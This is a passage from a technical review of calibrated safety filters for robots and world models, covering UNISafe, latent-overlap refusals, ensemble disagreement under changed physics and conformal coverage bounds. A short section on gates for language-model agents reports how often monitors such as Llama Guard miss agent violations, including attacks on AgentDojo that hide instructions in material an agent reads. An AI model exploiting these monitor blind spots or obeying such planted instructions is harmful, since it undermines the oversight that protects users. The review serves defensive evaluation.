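The second test used the round obstacle again. The training data contained 1,000 safe expert drives and 50 random ones, a few of which crashed. A filter without the uncertainty check labelled 30% of unsafe states safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starts, the backup policy avoided the obstacle 82% of the time with UNISafe and 63% without the check. Across all of the roughly 10,000 starts from which the car could avoid the obstacle, the two were almost equal, at 97% and 98%. The experiment also helped UNISafe by using the car's true position, which a real robot would not have, to switch off the uncertainty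 penalty outside the mapped area.

The uncertainty check stopped improving accuracy once the data covered the unsafe states. Seo and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states. With no random drives in the data, the filter scored 50% without the check, which is no better than chance, and 84% with it. With 50 random drives, the scores were 84% and 93%, and with 500, both filters scored 97%.

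### Plucking a block

In the next, harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter used two camera views and the arm's position sensors, and was tested from 1,000 random starts. The last row of the table shows UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure, the variance of the members' mean predictions.

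| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Blind to uncertainty | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, cruder measure | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

The paper's text lists UNISafe's standard version as having the lowest failure rate, but the version with the cruder measure failed two percentage points less often. With 1,000 starts, that difference could be due to chance. The standard version also completed 72% of tasks, against 54% for the other, and that gap is far too large to be chance. The standard version is therefore still the better choice unless unfinished tasks don't matter.

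Compared with the filter that ignores uncertainty, UNISafe had 10 fewer failures and 7 more unfinished runs per 100. It also overrode about five times as many actions. Its 38% override rate includes both necessary and needless overrides, and Seo and colleagues don't separate them, so we don't know how many safe actions UNISafe refused. Some overrides probably did little to hinder the task, since the success rate still rose.

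A filter that ignores uncertainty can cause more failures than having no filter. When Seo and colleagues replaced the task policy with one that imitates 200 safe demonstrations, it failed in 44% of runs without a filter and 51% with a filter that ignored uncertainty. UNISafe lowered the failure rate to 15%, but 28% of its runs ended unfinished. With blocks of varying size, weight and friction, the same task policy failed in 58% of runs without a filter, 62% with the filter that ignored uncertainty and 31% with UNISafe. As in the rectangle example, an overoptimistic prediction can lead the backup policy into danger.

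These experiments also tested whether a penalty for uncertainty, as in MOPO, could replace the filter. A task policy trained with such a penalty on recordings failed in 63% of runs. With UNISafe added, it failed in 26%, but another 33% of runs were unfinished and the filter overrode 60% of actions.

### Jenga with a real arm

In the hardware test, the arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which showed the tower collapsing. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 runs that had ended in collapse, this time with a filter. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that ignores uncertainty.

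That is a large difference, and it appeared on a real robot, but the filters differed in more than the uncertainty check. They also used different thresholds on the safety value, 0.05 for UNISafe and 0.2 for the other filter. Seo and colleagues raised the other filter's threshold because its values were inflated, which should have helped it. The replays also provide little evidence about needless refusals, since they all came from runs that had gone wrong. A separate demonstration with a human operator suggests that UNISafe permits careful tilting and pulling, but it produced no refusal rate.

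The blocks in the tower were always arranged the same way. UNISafe can't filter reliably when the arrangement is different, though it can often detect the problem. If even the backup policy's action causes too much disagreement, an extended version of the filter stops the robot and waits for a person. In demonstrations, the robot carried on when a block's colour changed slightly and halted when the images looked very different from the training data.

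UNISafe's conformal guarantee does not cover errors in the value function or the backup policy. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances. Predictions can be wrong even for familiar transitions, and the ensemble may not detect these errors.

### How many safe actions must a filter refuse?

Calibrating a filter on hazardous examples directly limits how often it misses hazards. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), for example, sets a robot's threshold using recorded action sequences that caused a spill. This leaves open how many safe actions the filter will refuse. Mootz and colleagues show that the latent representation partly determines that number, before anyone trains a classifier or chooses a threshold.

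If the encoder maps a safe situation and a dangerous one to the same latent, a filter that receives only the latent and the proposed action cannot distinguish them. Two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents into 100 clusters and similar actions into 9 bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

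Suppose the logged data fill three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 8 |

Cells B and C contain 40 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of B and C to avoid accepting a logged hazard, which means refusing those 40 safe transitions. It can accept all of A, which contains no hazards. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of needless refusals such a filter can have if it misses no logged hazards. Allowing a few misses can let the filter accept many more safe transitions. If it may miss 2 of the 10 hazards, it can accept cell B, and needless refusals fall from 40% to 10%.

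The size of the overlap depends on how finely one divides the data. With enough cells, every transition would have its own cell and the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so Mootz and colleagues use the overlap to compare encoders at the same resolution. The filter they deploy is a trained classifier that can distinguish transitions within a cell, so the overlap isn't a lower limit on that filter's refusals.

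### Three encoders in a maze

The comparison used the ball maze from the previous section. It included the planner's own latent, the separate encoder trained on safety labels, and a jointly trained latent from a world model whose training also used those labels.

The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent, 94–96% for the jointly trained one and 44–46% for the separate encoder. With 200 clusters instead of 100, the figures fell to about 85%, 80% and 37%, but the separate encoder still performed much better than the other two.

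Mootz and colleagues then trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated it at several levels. The table gives the share of safe actions each filter refused. The last column is for a reference filter that receives the ball's true position and speed and the block's true position.

| Permitted miss rate | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate encoder | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
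| 0.2% | 67% | 64% | 28% | 60% |
| 1% | 40% | 43% | 21% | 38% |
| 2% | 30% | 32% | 16% | 26% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 16% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% |

With the planner's latent, tightening the miss rate from 2% to 0.2% more than doubles the needless refusals. Of every 1,000 logged actions, about 168 were hazards and 832 were safe. At a 2% miss rate, each filter would accept about 3 of the hazards. The filter would also refuse about 250 of the safe actions with the planner's latent, compared with about 130 with the separate encoder.

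Missing information can't explain the results in the last column. The true state contains everything that matters, yet the classifier refused more safe actions with it than with the separate encoder at every level. Raw positions were apparently harder for the small classifier to use than a latent already shaped by safety labels. That shaping may also explain part of the separate encoder's advantage over the planner's latent, although the planner's latent lacked information about the block as well.

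When the filters guarded a planner, all three reduced collisions, but two also kept it from reaching many goals. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, and 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With the filter that used a separate encoder, it still reached 72% of the goals, and collisions fell to 7%. With the filter that used the planner's latent, collisions fell to 4%, but the planner reached only 39% of the goals because the filter often braked the ball until time ran out. With the jointly trained latent, collisions fell to 1% and goals reached fell to 32%. A designer who cares only about collisions would choose this last filter, even though it refused the most safe actions at the 2% level.

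The conformal guarantee doesn't extend to this planner test, because the calibration hazards came from random actions and a planner proposes different ones. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to planners for future work, along with tests on other world models and on hardware.

### Choosing among several calibrated filters

An ensemble can also consist of complete filters, each with its own value function and backup policy. *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2024) found that diverse ensembles distinguished safe from unsafe driving situations better than single models. The follow-up, *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025), calibrates each filter and lets it control a simulated car.

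A learned value function may overstate how well its backup policy performs. To measure this, Tabbara and colleagues start the backup policy from 10,000 sampled states and record how far the predicted value exceeds the safety value the policy achieves. The excess at the conformal rank becomes a margin q, and the filter lets the task policy continue only if the predicted value exceeds q. The margin is larger when the value function is more overconfident, so no one has to guess the threshold.

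The test required the car to overtake one vehicle on a highway and avoid an oncoming one. Each filter had 50 trials at a conformal level of 6%.

| Filter | Margin q | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Member 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Member 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Member 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Member 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Member 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Ensemble, best member chosen at every step | – | 4% |

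Every filter was much better than no filter. In every trial without a violation, the car finished its manoeuvre, so the filters didn't cause any time-outs. The results don't include the share of safe actions that the filters refused.

Tabbara and colleagues describe the ensemble as matching its best member, although the ensemble had a violation rate of 4% and member 3 had a rate of 2%, a difference of one trial. More important in practice, the ensemble came close to its best member without anyone having to know which member that was, and despite including member 2.

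The largest margin coincided with the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that member 2's filter intervened so early that its backup policy had to act in situations it had rarely met in training. Stricter thresholds didn't steadily reduce violations either, though with 50 trials some of this may be noise. A stricter threshold is safer only if the backup policy can handle the extra situations in which it has to act.

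The ensemble lets the task policy continue if any one member's calibrated value is above zero, whereas ActSafe requires every model to predict safety. The ensemble's rule is more permissive because a car needs only one backup policy that works. But choosing the member with the highest value favours members that happen to be too optimistic. The 6% level applies to each member separately, so with five members the chance that at least one overstates its safety can be as high as 30%.

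Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that calibration also changes the filter, and therefore the states the car visits. They add a second stage that runs the finished filter from new random starts and counts failures, much as Lin and Bansal do. For 2 failures in 50 trials, the formula from the previous section gives a failure rate of at most about 12% with 95% confidence. A tighter bound would need many more trials. The online filter ACoFi, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), instead adjusts its caution during operation.

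### Planning with error margins

A filter that only accepts or refuses actions can repeatedly stop a task policy without offering another way to the goal. The method in *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) builds the calibrated errors into the plan. Like Koller and colleagues' controller, it keeps a whole region of likely outcomes around the planned path away from danger. It plans in a small latent representation computed from camera images.

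Conformal prediction sets three limits. The first bounds the world model's error at each step. If a ten-step plan may have at most a 10% probability of leaving its region, each step is allowed 1%, so that the ten probabilities add up to at most 10%. The second is a classifier's threshold for recognising dangerous latents, which is calibrated on images of violations. The third keeps the plan inside an ellipsoid that contains 90% of the calibration latents.

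In one task, a robot arm had to move a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 centimetres. In another, two arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle. Nath and colleagues ran about 35 trials of each method on each task.

| Method | Cube, safe | Rope, safe | Rope, safe and goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without constraints | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Latent safety filter | 0% | 37% | 37% |
| Constraints without error margins | 25% | 78% | 69% |
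| Constraints with calibrated margins | 94% | 100% | 89% |

Judging by the third and fourth rows, the margins seem to account for much of the improvement, since the planner already avoided predicted danger without them. They only slightly reduced how often the rope reached its goal, from 92% of trials without margins to 89% with the full method. The latent safety filter, which Nath and colleagues built on their own world model following Nakamura and colleagues' design, made the rope task less safe than using no filter. In a third task, which limited the angle of a jointed arm, both it and the new method scored 100%.

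These results are better than the theory suggests. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the permitted error probability to 40%, so the theorem guarantees at best a 60% chance that a plan stays in its region. For the rope and the cube, the error region has the same shape and size everywhere, so it doesn't widen where data are sparse. Only the ellipsoid of familiar latents guards against larger errors there. The calibration data came from the same expert runs as the training data. If the world model trained on any of the calibration transitions, its calibrated errors are too small.

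Nath and colleagues also tested their planner with a real rope, but only without safety constraints. All the evidence for the margins therefore comes from simulation, and 35 safe trials out of 35 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 8% at 95% confidence.

### Learning about the other road user

More information can reduce both failures and refusals of safe actions. Suppose a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be on foot or on a Segway. A filter that considers only positions and speeds must always allow for a Segway moving at 8 metres per second. A belief-space filter also tracks how probable each possibility is. Once the observed movements make the Segway improbable, it plans for a pedestrian at about 2 metres per second and needs less room.

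*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) compares a belief-space filter with a filter without beliefs in 1,000 simulated encounters with a person whose movements are optimised to cause an accident. With the belief-space filter, 94.3% of encounters stayed safe and the car completed its task in 99.8%. Without beliefs, 77.7% stayed safe and the car completed its task in 37.6%. Neither filter had a conformal threshold in this comparison, so the improvement came from the additional information and the training that used it.

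Relying on the car's beliefs about the person adds a new risk, because those beliefs can be wrong. The simulated person learned to move ambiguously, which kept the car's estimates close to even. Hu ran the filter 20,000 times and counted 438 failures, which certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34% with very high confidence. In 475 of the runs, the person did something the car's beliefs had ruled out, and 338 of these ended in failure. Only about 0.5% of the remaining runs failed.

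Raising the threshold on the safety value would improve the certified rate, but it would also exclude many starts where the beliefs are reliable. Hu instead trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the beliefs would fail, and the filter operates only if the classifier accepts the start. Among accepted starts, failures fell to 107 in 20,000, and the certified rate rose to 99.21%. The classifier rejected 4.67% of starts. For those, a human or a more cautious filter would have to take over.

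The certificate holds for the simulated person's behaviour and for starts drawn in the same way. It also assumes that the filter's actions don't change how encounters unfold, which is doubtful when a person reacts to a braking car. Hu expects, on empirical grounds, that less aggressive people will cause fewer failures, but the certificate doesn't cover this.

### Gates for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to calibrate similar checks for language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as search engines or payment systems. The gate in *T-Lens* (2026) blocks calls that look mistaken. Its threshold is set using 209 to 383 calls made in response to requests that did require a tool, so calibration limits how often the gate blocks needed calls, but not how often it lets mistaken ones through. With a 5% target, the gate blocked 6.3% of the needed calls in the test data, and two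 other scores calibrated in the same way blocked 7.5% and 7.7%. The calibration and test calls came from different sources, so they were only approximately exchangeable.

Calibration increased misses in a related experiment, though the language model tested only sorted emails. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrated the threshold at which Claude Sonnet 4 flags a message as malicious. False alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8% of legitimate emails, while misses doubled from 6.2% to 12.5%. The model's scores took only 10 or 11 different values, so there were few thresholds to choose from.

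The choice of score matters here as much as it did in the maze. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a widely available classifier for harmful content, as a check on agents' actions, without conformal calibration. It missed 15% of a curated set of violations and blocked 9% of harmless actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, it missed 46% of violations and blocked 10% of harmless actions. The classifier's training categories only partly match the ways an agent can break its rules. The test also used only its "safe" or "unsafe" verdict, so there was no threshold to adjust to catch more attacks.

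## Does model disagreement rise where the model is wrong?

Disagreement among models often ranks their one-step prediction errors well when conditions resemble the training data. It can fail when the dynamics change, because the models' inputs may still resemble the training data, and then nothing makes their predictions diverge. Over long imagined rollouts, in which a model feeds its own predictions back in, disagreement often ranks errors less well or becomes far too small. The best results come from models of a few measured variables rather than camera images.

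The first large tests of uncertainty under changed conditions used image classifiers. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distorted test photographs in 80 ways, for example by blurring them. Every method's confidence became less accurate as the distortion grew, but ensembles did best on most measures. In the worst quarter of tests on small photographs of ten kinds of object, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was at least 29 percentage points for a single network and 11 for an ensemble. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained ensembles of dynamics models on recordings of two simulated running robots and tested them on recordings made with other task policies. The ensemble's spread had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true error, where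 1 means both put the predictions in the same order and 0 means no relation.

### A slippery floor

Both studies changed the inputs but not the rule that links inputs to outcomes. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, changed that rule by altering the physics of a simulated task in which a round pusher shoves a T-shaped block across a table. The world model, DINO-WM, uses a large pretrained, frozen image encoder to turn each camera frame into a list of features. A smaller network then predicts the next frame's features from the last three frames and the pusher's actions. Khan and Šiljak trained three of these predictors on random resamples of the recordings and measured how much they disagreed.

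A small error in the features does not necessarily mean that the block is where the model predicts. To measure errors in physical units, Khan and Šiljak trained a separate network to read the block's position from the features. On held-out data it was accurate to 2.7 pixels, less than a tenth of the thickness of the T's limbs. They then ran each of 200 simulated pushes twice, with the same start and actions, and changed one condition midway through the second run. The predictors received the three latest real frames at every step, so their inputs could include evidence of the change.

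The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged run. "Surprise" is the gap between the features the model predicted and the features of the observed frame.

| Change | Error in block position | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00, then 0.74 two steps later |
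| New lighting, same physics | 1.04 | – | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, where the block keeps sliding after a push, the position error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. An alarm threshold that flagged 5% of unchanged runs would have flagged only 2% of those on the slippery floor. A conformal threshold set on familiar data limits only false alarms, so its guarantee would not rule out such missed errors.

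The lighting change did not affect the block's motion, and the 4% rise in position error comes from misreading the relit images. Disagreement rose more after this change than after any physical change, but the difference between lighting and friction was small and disappeared in a check with 30 runs. The safer conclusion is that disagreement barely responded to the physical changes, not that it responds especially strongly to lighting.

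### Why the predictors had nothing to disagree about

Each predictor computes a forecast fᵢ(x) from an input x, here the recent frames and actions. Disagreement is the spread of f₁(x), f₂(x) and f₃(x), so it depends only on x. The error also depends on y, what happens next. If the floor changes y but not x, the error grows while disagreement stays the same. A change in dynamics can raise disagreement only if it changes later inputs in a way the predictors have learned to use.

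For example, if a model receives only the position and heading of the car on the slippery floor, its inputs don't show the change. The last three images do show it, because the car's positions are 7.5 centimetres apart instead of 5. But a model trained on a car moving at constant speed didn't need to learn to measure that distance, because it could predict the next position well enough by adding 5 centimetres to the latest one.

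The same thing seems to have happened with the block. A separate classifier that compared frames from a slippery run and an ordinary one could tell which was which 77% of the time, so the frozen features carried some evidence of the change. To test whether the predictors used it, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the latest one. On the slippery floor this removed a typical movement of 46 pixels, but it changed the feature error by less than 3% for every predictor, and the error of the published DINO-WM model fell slightly. Replacing the earlier frames with ones from a different run raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore used what the earlier frames showed but made little use of how the block had moved between them.

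This is because a predictor could fit the training data without measuring the block's motion. On the normal floor the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the latest frame and the action nearly determine the next frame. All the recordings also had the same friction.

This account explains why disagreement didn't rise on the slippery floor, but not why it fell. Disagreement normally increases with the block's movement, and the block moved almost twice as far on the slippery floor. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar amounts of movement, the fall became larger. One plausible reason, which they didn't test, is that a moving block in the ordinary runs is in contact with the pusher, and contact is hard to predict. A sliding block is often clear of the pusher, so all three predictors may agree, wrongly, that it will stay where it is.

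If this account is right, adding more predictors of the same kind won't help, because they would all fail to use the same evidence. Training on several kinds of floor would probably solve the friction problem, but the next robot may meet a change in something else that was constant in the recordings, such as the block's weight. The predictor could instead estimate friction from recent motion, as some walking robots do with about half a second of history. Khan and Šiljak propose testing whether disagreement among such predictors would respond to a slippery floor.

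### From one step to fifteen

Even when the environment did not change, disagreement tracked error less closely at longer horizons. Its rank correlation with the error in the block's position was 0.56 one step ahead, but fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step when the predictors used their own earlier forecasts as input. A filter that predicts many steps ahead before accepting an action would rely on disagreement where it is least reliable.

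These correlations compare runs at the same step. Pooling all steps gives a higher correlation, because errors and disagreement both grow with time. In Khan and Šiljak's experiments, the step count ranked the pooled errors as well as disagreement did. An ensemble that needs three times as much computation should rank them better than the step count does.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* reports an ensemble whose disagreement rose with its prediction error. The paper tests the published trained model of RWM-U, which learns the motion of a four-legged robot from measured variables, such as joint positions, and uses disagreement as a reward penalty. Across 20 separate stretches of recorded walking, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the total error over the first 100 steps. This correlation pools all steps, so the passage of time accounts for part of it, but disagreement ranked the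 errors better than a step counter did from the eighth step on.

### Right order, one-thirtieth of the size

The quadruped's uncertainty estimates, however, were much too small. At 100 steps, the published model's one-standard-deviation intervals contained 4.6% of outcomes instead of about 68%. The spread would have to be 31 times as large to reach 68%.

Part of the shortfall is present after a single step, before errors can accumulate, when the spread would need to be 6.6 times as large. In RWM-U, the five members share about 89% of the parameters behind each prediction, which makes shared mistakes more likely. One recurrent network, the trunk, summarises the robot's history, and five small output networks each make a prediction from that summary. If the summary omits something about the ground, none of the five predictions can reflect it.

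The rollout procedure keeps the spread from growing. After each step, the published code averages the five models' predictions and gives every model this average as its next input. Suppose two models predict that the car will move 5.0 and 5.2 centimetres per step. After 100 steps, they would be 20 centimetres apart if each continued from its own predictions, but only 0.2 centimetres apart if both continued from the average, because each step would start from the same place. The spread therefore measures only the disagreement about the latest step.

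*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* tests several ways to raise coverage. Letting each ensemble member continue from its own predictions raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. In newly trained ensembles that also used separate rollouts, coverage was 42% with a shared trunk and 48% with three fully separate networks. The separate networks had more parameters in total, so the shared trunk may not account for the whole difference.

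Rescaling the spread can close more of the gap, but the factor must differ by horizon, growing from 6.6 at one step to 42 at 368 steps. With factors fitted on nine recordings and tested on the tenth, one-standard-deviation coverage for the published model came within ten percentage points of the target at every horizon. Wider intervals still covered too few outcomes. At 100 steps, two standard deviations covered 84% of outcomes instead of 95%, because very large errors, which matter most for a safety filter, were more common than under a normal distribution.

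The factors also transferred unevenly to recordings that newly trained models had never used. Coverage at 100 steps averaged 67%, but only 72 of 180 checks met the calibration target. The good average combined cases that were too confident with others that were too cautious, which the marginal guarantees of conformal prediction also allow.

RWM-U also outputs an estimate σ of the noise, and that estimate collapses to zero for a simpler reason. On average, the implemented training loss equals the squared error plus σ², and this sum is smallest when σ is zero, whatever the actual noise. The usual ensemble loss doesn't have this flaw. RWM-U's penalty doesn't use σ, but UPSi's certainty score compares the noise estimate with disagreement, so a σ near zero would make almost every action look uncertain.

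These measurements come from one robot with one gait, and the paper did not train a policy to see how much harm the wrong scale does.

### Rollouts that return to familiar states

Disagreement can also stay small while errors accumulate for reasons other than averaging. Berger and colleagues studied Dreamer-type recurrent world models, in which they had seen predictions drift back toward familiar states. They trained each model on camera images from four simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task, and added an ensemble of five small predictors. Starting from the states where these predictors disagreed least and most, they used the model to predict 50 steps ahead. They then decoded the robot's posture from the predicted latents and compared it with the posture that the same actions produced in the simulator.

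Prediction errors grew whether the models started from familiar or unfamiliar states. With familiar starts, disagreement stayed low throughout. With unfamiliar ones, it began high but soon fell to about the same low level, although the predicted posture was still wrong. The models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave.

Some of the fall in disagreement was to be expected, because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement, and an extreme value is usually followed by a less extreme one. That can't explain the results from familiar states, where errors grew without a matching rise in disagreement. A filter such as UNISafe keeps the worst margin along an imagined rollout, so the initial peak would still count as a failure. Errors that grow gradually from familiar starts are more dangerous because there may be no peak to detect.

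Khan and Šiljak did not reproduce the drift. In their model, disagreement rose roughly linearly over 50 steps but ranked the errors poorly. Architecture may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues suspect that the drift comes from how Dreamer-type models learn to compress images, whereas DINO-WM's encoder is frozen. They also found that an ensemble trained on a running robot's measured variables made unstable predictions from an unfamiliar start instead of settling into familiar motion. So the drift is probably not a general property of ensembles, but low disagreement late in a rollout is weak evidence of accuracy in either kind of image model.

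### Unfamiliar actions and misleading features

A change of policy can make disagreement a worse guide to error even when the physics stays the same. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five predictors that, like those of Khan and Šiljak, shared a frozen image encoder. The task was to make the Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, run. When a policy for that task chose the actions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted features. With random actions the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. In a further test, disagreement ranked the errors less accurately as either the starting situation or the later actions moved away from those of the task policy.

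Random actions are an extreme case, but a backup policy's evasive manoeuvres pose a milder version of the same problem.

One obvious correction is to combine disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. Vakalis weighted the two equally, which slightly improved the ranking for the original predictors. For two other types of world model, the same formula lowered the rank correlation with error from 0.776 to 0.756 and from 0.417 to 0.388, so a correction that works for one type of model needs testing again before use on another. Disagreement alone was still informative for those two types, even across a mix of familiar and unfamiliar situations, so the near-zero result doesn't apply to all models.

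Most of these correlations concern errors in features, and a model can have a small feature error but a large physical one. Vakalis made the same small changes to the robot's motor commands in the simulator and in three models of another type, then compared the effects on the robot's speed five steps later. Across all features, the predicted changes pointed in nearly the right direction. But the part that represented speed was almost at right angles to the true effect and about twice as large, so predicting no effect would have been more accurate.

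This supports Khan and Šiljak's decision to measure errors in the position of the block. They also found that disagreement ranked feature errors much better than physical ones. The physical error is the one that matters for a filter, because a car can hit an obstacle even if most of the predicted image is correct.

### Counting evidence instead

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, propose estimating uncertainty from the amount of experience behind a prediction. Their method works with world models whose latent consists of variables with a fixed number of possible values. For each possible value, the network outputs an amount of evidence that can't be negative. If S is the total evidence, the uncertainty, which Wen and colleagues call doubt, is

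u = W / (W + S)

where W is a fixed constant, set to 2 in their main example. With no evidence, u is 1. With S = 2 it is 0.5, and with S = 198 it is 0.01. Two predictions can both put 90% of their evidence on the same value and still have very different doubts, because one may rest on 2 units of evidence and the other on 198.

The network must be trained to count experience correctly, so Wen and colleagues add a penalty that pushes all evidence toward zero. The ordinary training loss counteracts this penalty only for combinations of scene and action that occur in the data, so evidence should remain for those combinations and disappear for others.

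They also carry doubt forward through a rollout. If the smallest permitted doubt is 1%, a step with doubt u has a trust of (1 − u)/0.99, and the trust in a whole rollout is the product over its steps. Fifteen steps with a doubt of 5% each leave a trust of about 0.54. Unlike the spread in RWM-U's averaged rollout, this trust can't recover after an uncertain step. On three simulated robot tasks, Wen and colleagues discarded the least trusted fifth of predictions at each depth of the rollout, which reduced the error of the remaining predictions by up to 23%.

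Their main comparison covers four types of world model and 17 other ways of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles. In one test, they opened a sealed door in a maze after training and compared frames from the new room with frames from familiar places. Uncertainty was higher for the new room in 77% to 96% of pairs, depending on the model. For an ensemble of small predictors, the range was 33% to 83%. For an ensemble of complete models, which they tested with only one of the four types, it was 21%. Guessing would give 50%, so that ensemble was usually less uncertain about the new room than about the familiar place.

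The other test replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. On the robot tasks, estimated uncertainty rose to between 1.3 and 5.6 times its usual level. The small ensemble's disagreement ranged from 0.86 to 4.18 times its usual level, and in several cases it hardly changed. These are strong results for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they come from the method's developers and need an independent test.

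Wen and colleagues don't show that epistemic uncertainty would detect a slippery floor. They compute it from the current latent and action, so, as with disagreement, it stays low when those inputs look familiar, whatever happens next. By design, a new observation can reduce the uncertainty about a step but never raise it, so a surprising outcome can raise uncertainty only by making later inputs look unfamiliar.

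Uncertainty also rises after harmless changes. Wen and colleagues triggered the alarm by repainting a room without moving its walls. In one demonstration this helped, because the agent left a repainted dead end early and reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. In a safety filter, the same kind of change could cause a series of needless refusals.

### Small ensembles, single tasks and simpler states

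Khan and Šiljak's experiment used only three predictors, but every pair led to the same conclusions as all three, so a few more of the same kind would probably not change the direction of the result. In other work on ensemble size, Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, although up to 50 brought further gains, and Lu and colleagues found no consistent best number for dynamics models.

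A more serious weakness is that the predictors received only about 5% of the training steps of the published DINO-WM model. Better training could change how often an alarm goes off, but the published model also ignored the block's motion, so short training doesn't explain the central failure. The narrow choice of task might explain it. Khan and Šiljak studied one pushing task in which motion was almost redundant, while a model trained on thrown or rolling objects would have had to measure motion.

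The strongest evidence that disagreement rises with model error comes from robots that measure their own state directly. In a test designed to be difficult, Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the learned models with no penalty for uncertainty. They selected the policies whose predicted rewards most exceeded the real ones and replayed their actions in the simulator. Even for these policies, the rank correlation between the ensemble's spread and the true error was 0.61 for one robot and 0.79 for the other.

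The spread was also better at finding large errors than at finding states far from the data. It was higher for one of the largest 10% of errors than for a smaller error 90% of the time, and higher for one of the most distant 10% of states than for a closer state 79% of the time. This is useful for a filter because a model can be accurate far from its data, and refusing every distant state would block safe actions.

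All of these tests kept the robots' physics fixed, so they support using disagreement against covariate shift. The objection about changed dynamics remains, and it applies to the car with three state variables as much as to a camera image. In Khan and Šiljak's table, surprise doubled on the slippery floor while disagreement fell. Filters such as Cao and Bansal's use surprise, in the form of observed prediction error, but it is available only after the robot has acted.

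## How much coverage is lost when deployment differs from the calibration data?

If conditions change once and then stay fixed, the coverage of conformal prediction falls by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the calibration data and the new cases. This bound is often too loose to be useful. If only the mix of states and actions has changed, engineers can correct the coverage by weighting the calibration cases. In a test on robot recordings, this raised coverage from 55% to 91%. Weighting doesn't help in states that are missing from the calibration data, or when the same action now has a different result. Robust conformal prediction can account for such changes by using a wider margin, but only if engineers can say in advance how large the change may be.

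### The total variation bound

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Let P be the distribution of the calibration cases and Q the distribution after the change. Once the threshold is fixed, "the true outcome falls inside the predicted set" is an event like any other, so its probability can differ by at most TV(P, Q). For a target coverage of 1 − α, this gives

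coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q)

The car that moves to a cramped room spends 50% of its steps near the obstacle instead of 5%. If nothing else about its driving changes, the distance is 45 percentage points, so the bound guarantees coverage of about 45%. Actual coverage was 47.5%. The loss was close to the worst case because the car's intervals never contained the truth near the obstacle. If they had contained it as often there as elsewhere, the move would not have reduced coverage.

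Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that allows every calibration case to have its own distribution. They also show that the bound depends only on the distance between the distributions of scores. Repainting a room can change every camera image, so that the distance between the distributions of images is 1, but coverage stays the same if the model's errors do. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further by replacing the total variation distance with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is often much smaller. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores.

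The bound is least useful for rare errors. A distance of one percentage point hardly matters for 90% intervals, but it could raise a filter's miss rate from 0.1% to 1.1%. A limit on how much more common each kind of hazard can become works better here. If no kind is more than 1.2 times as common in deployment as in the calibration data, the miss rate can rise only from 0.1% to 0.12%.

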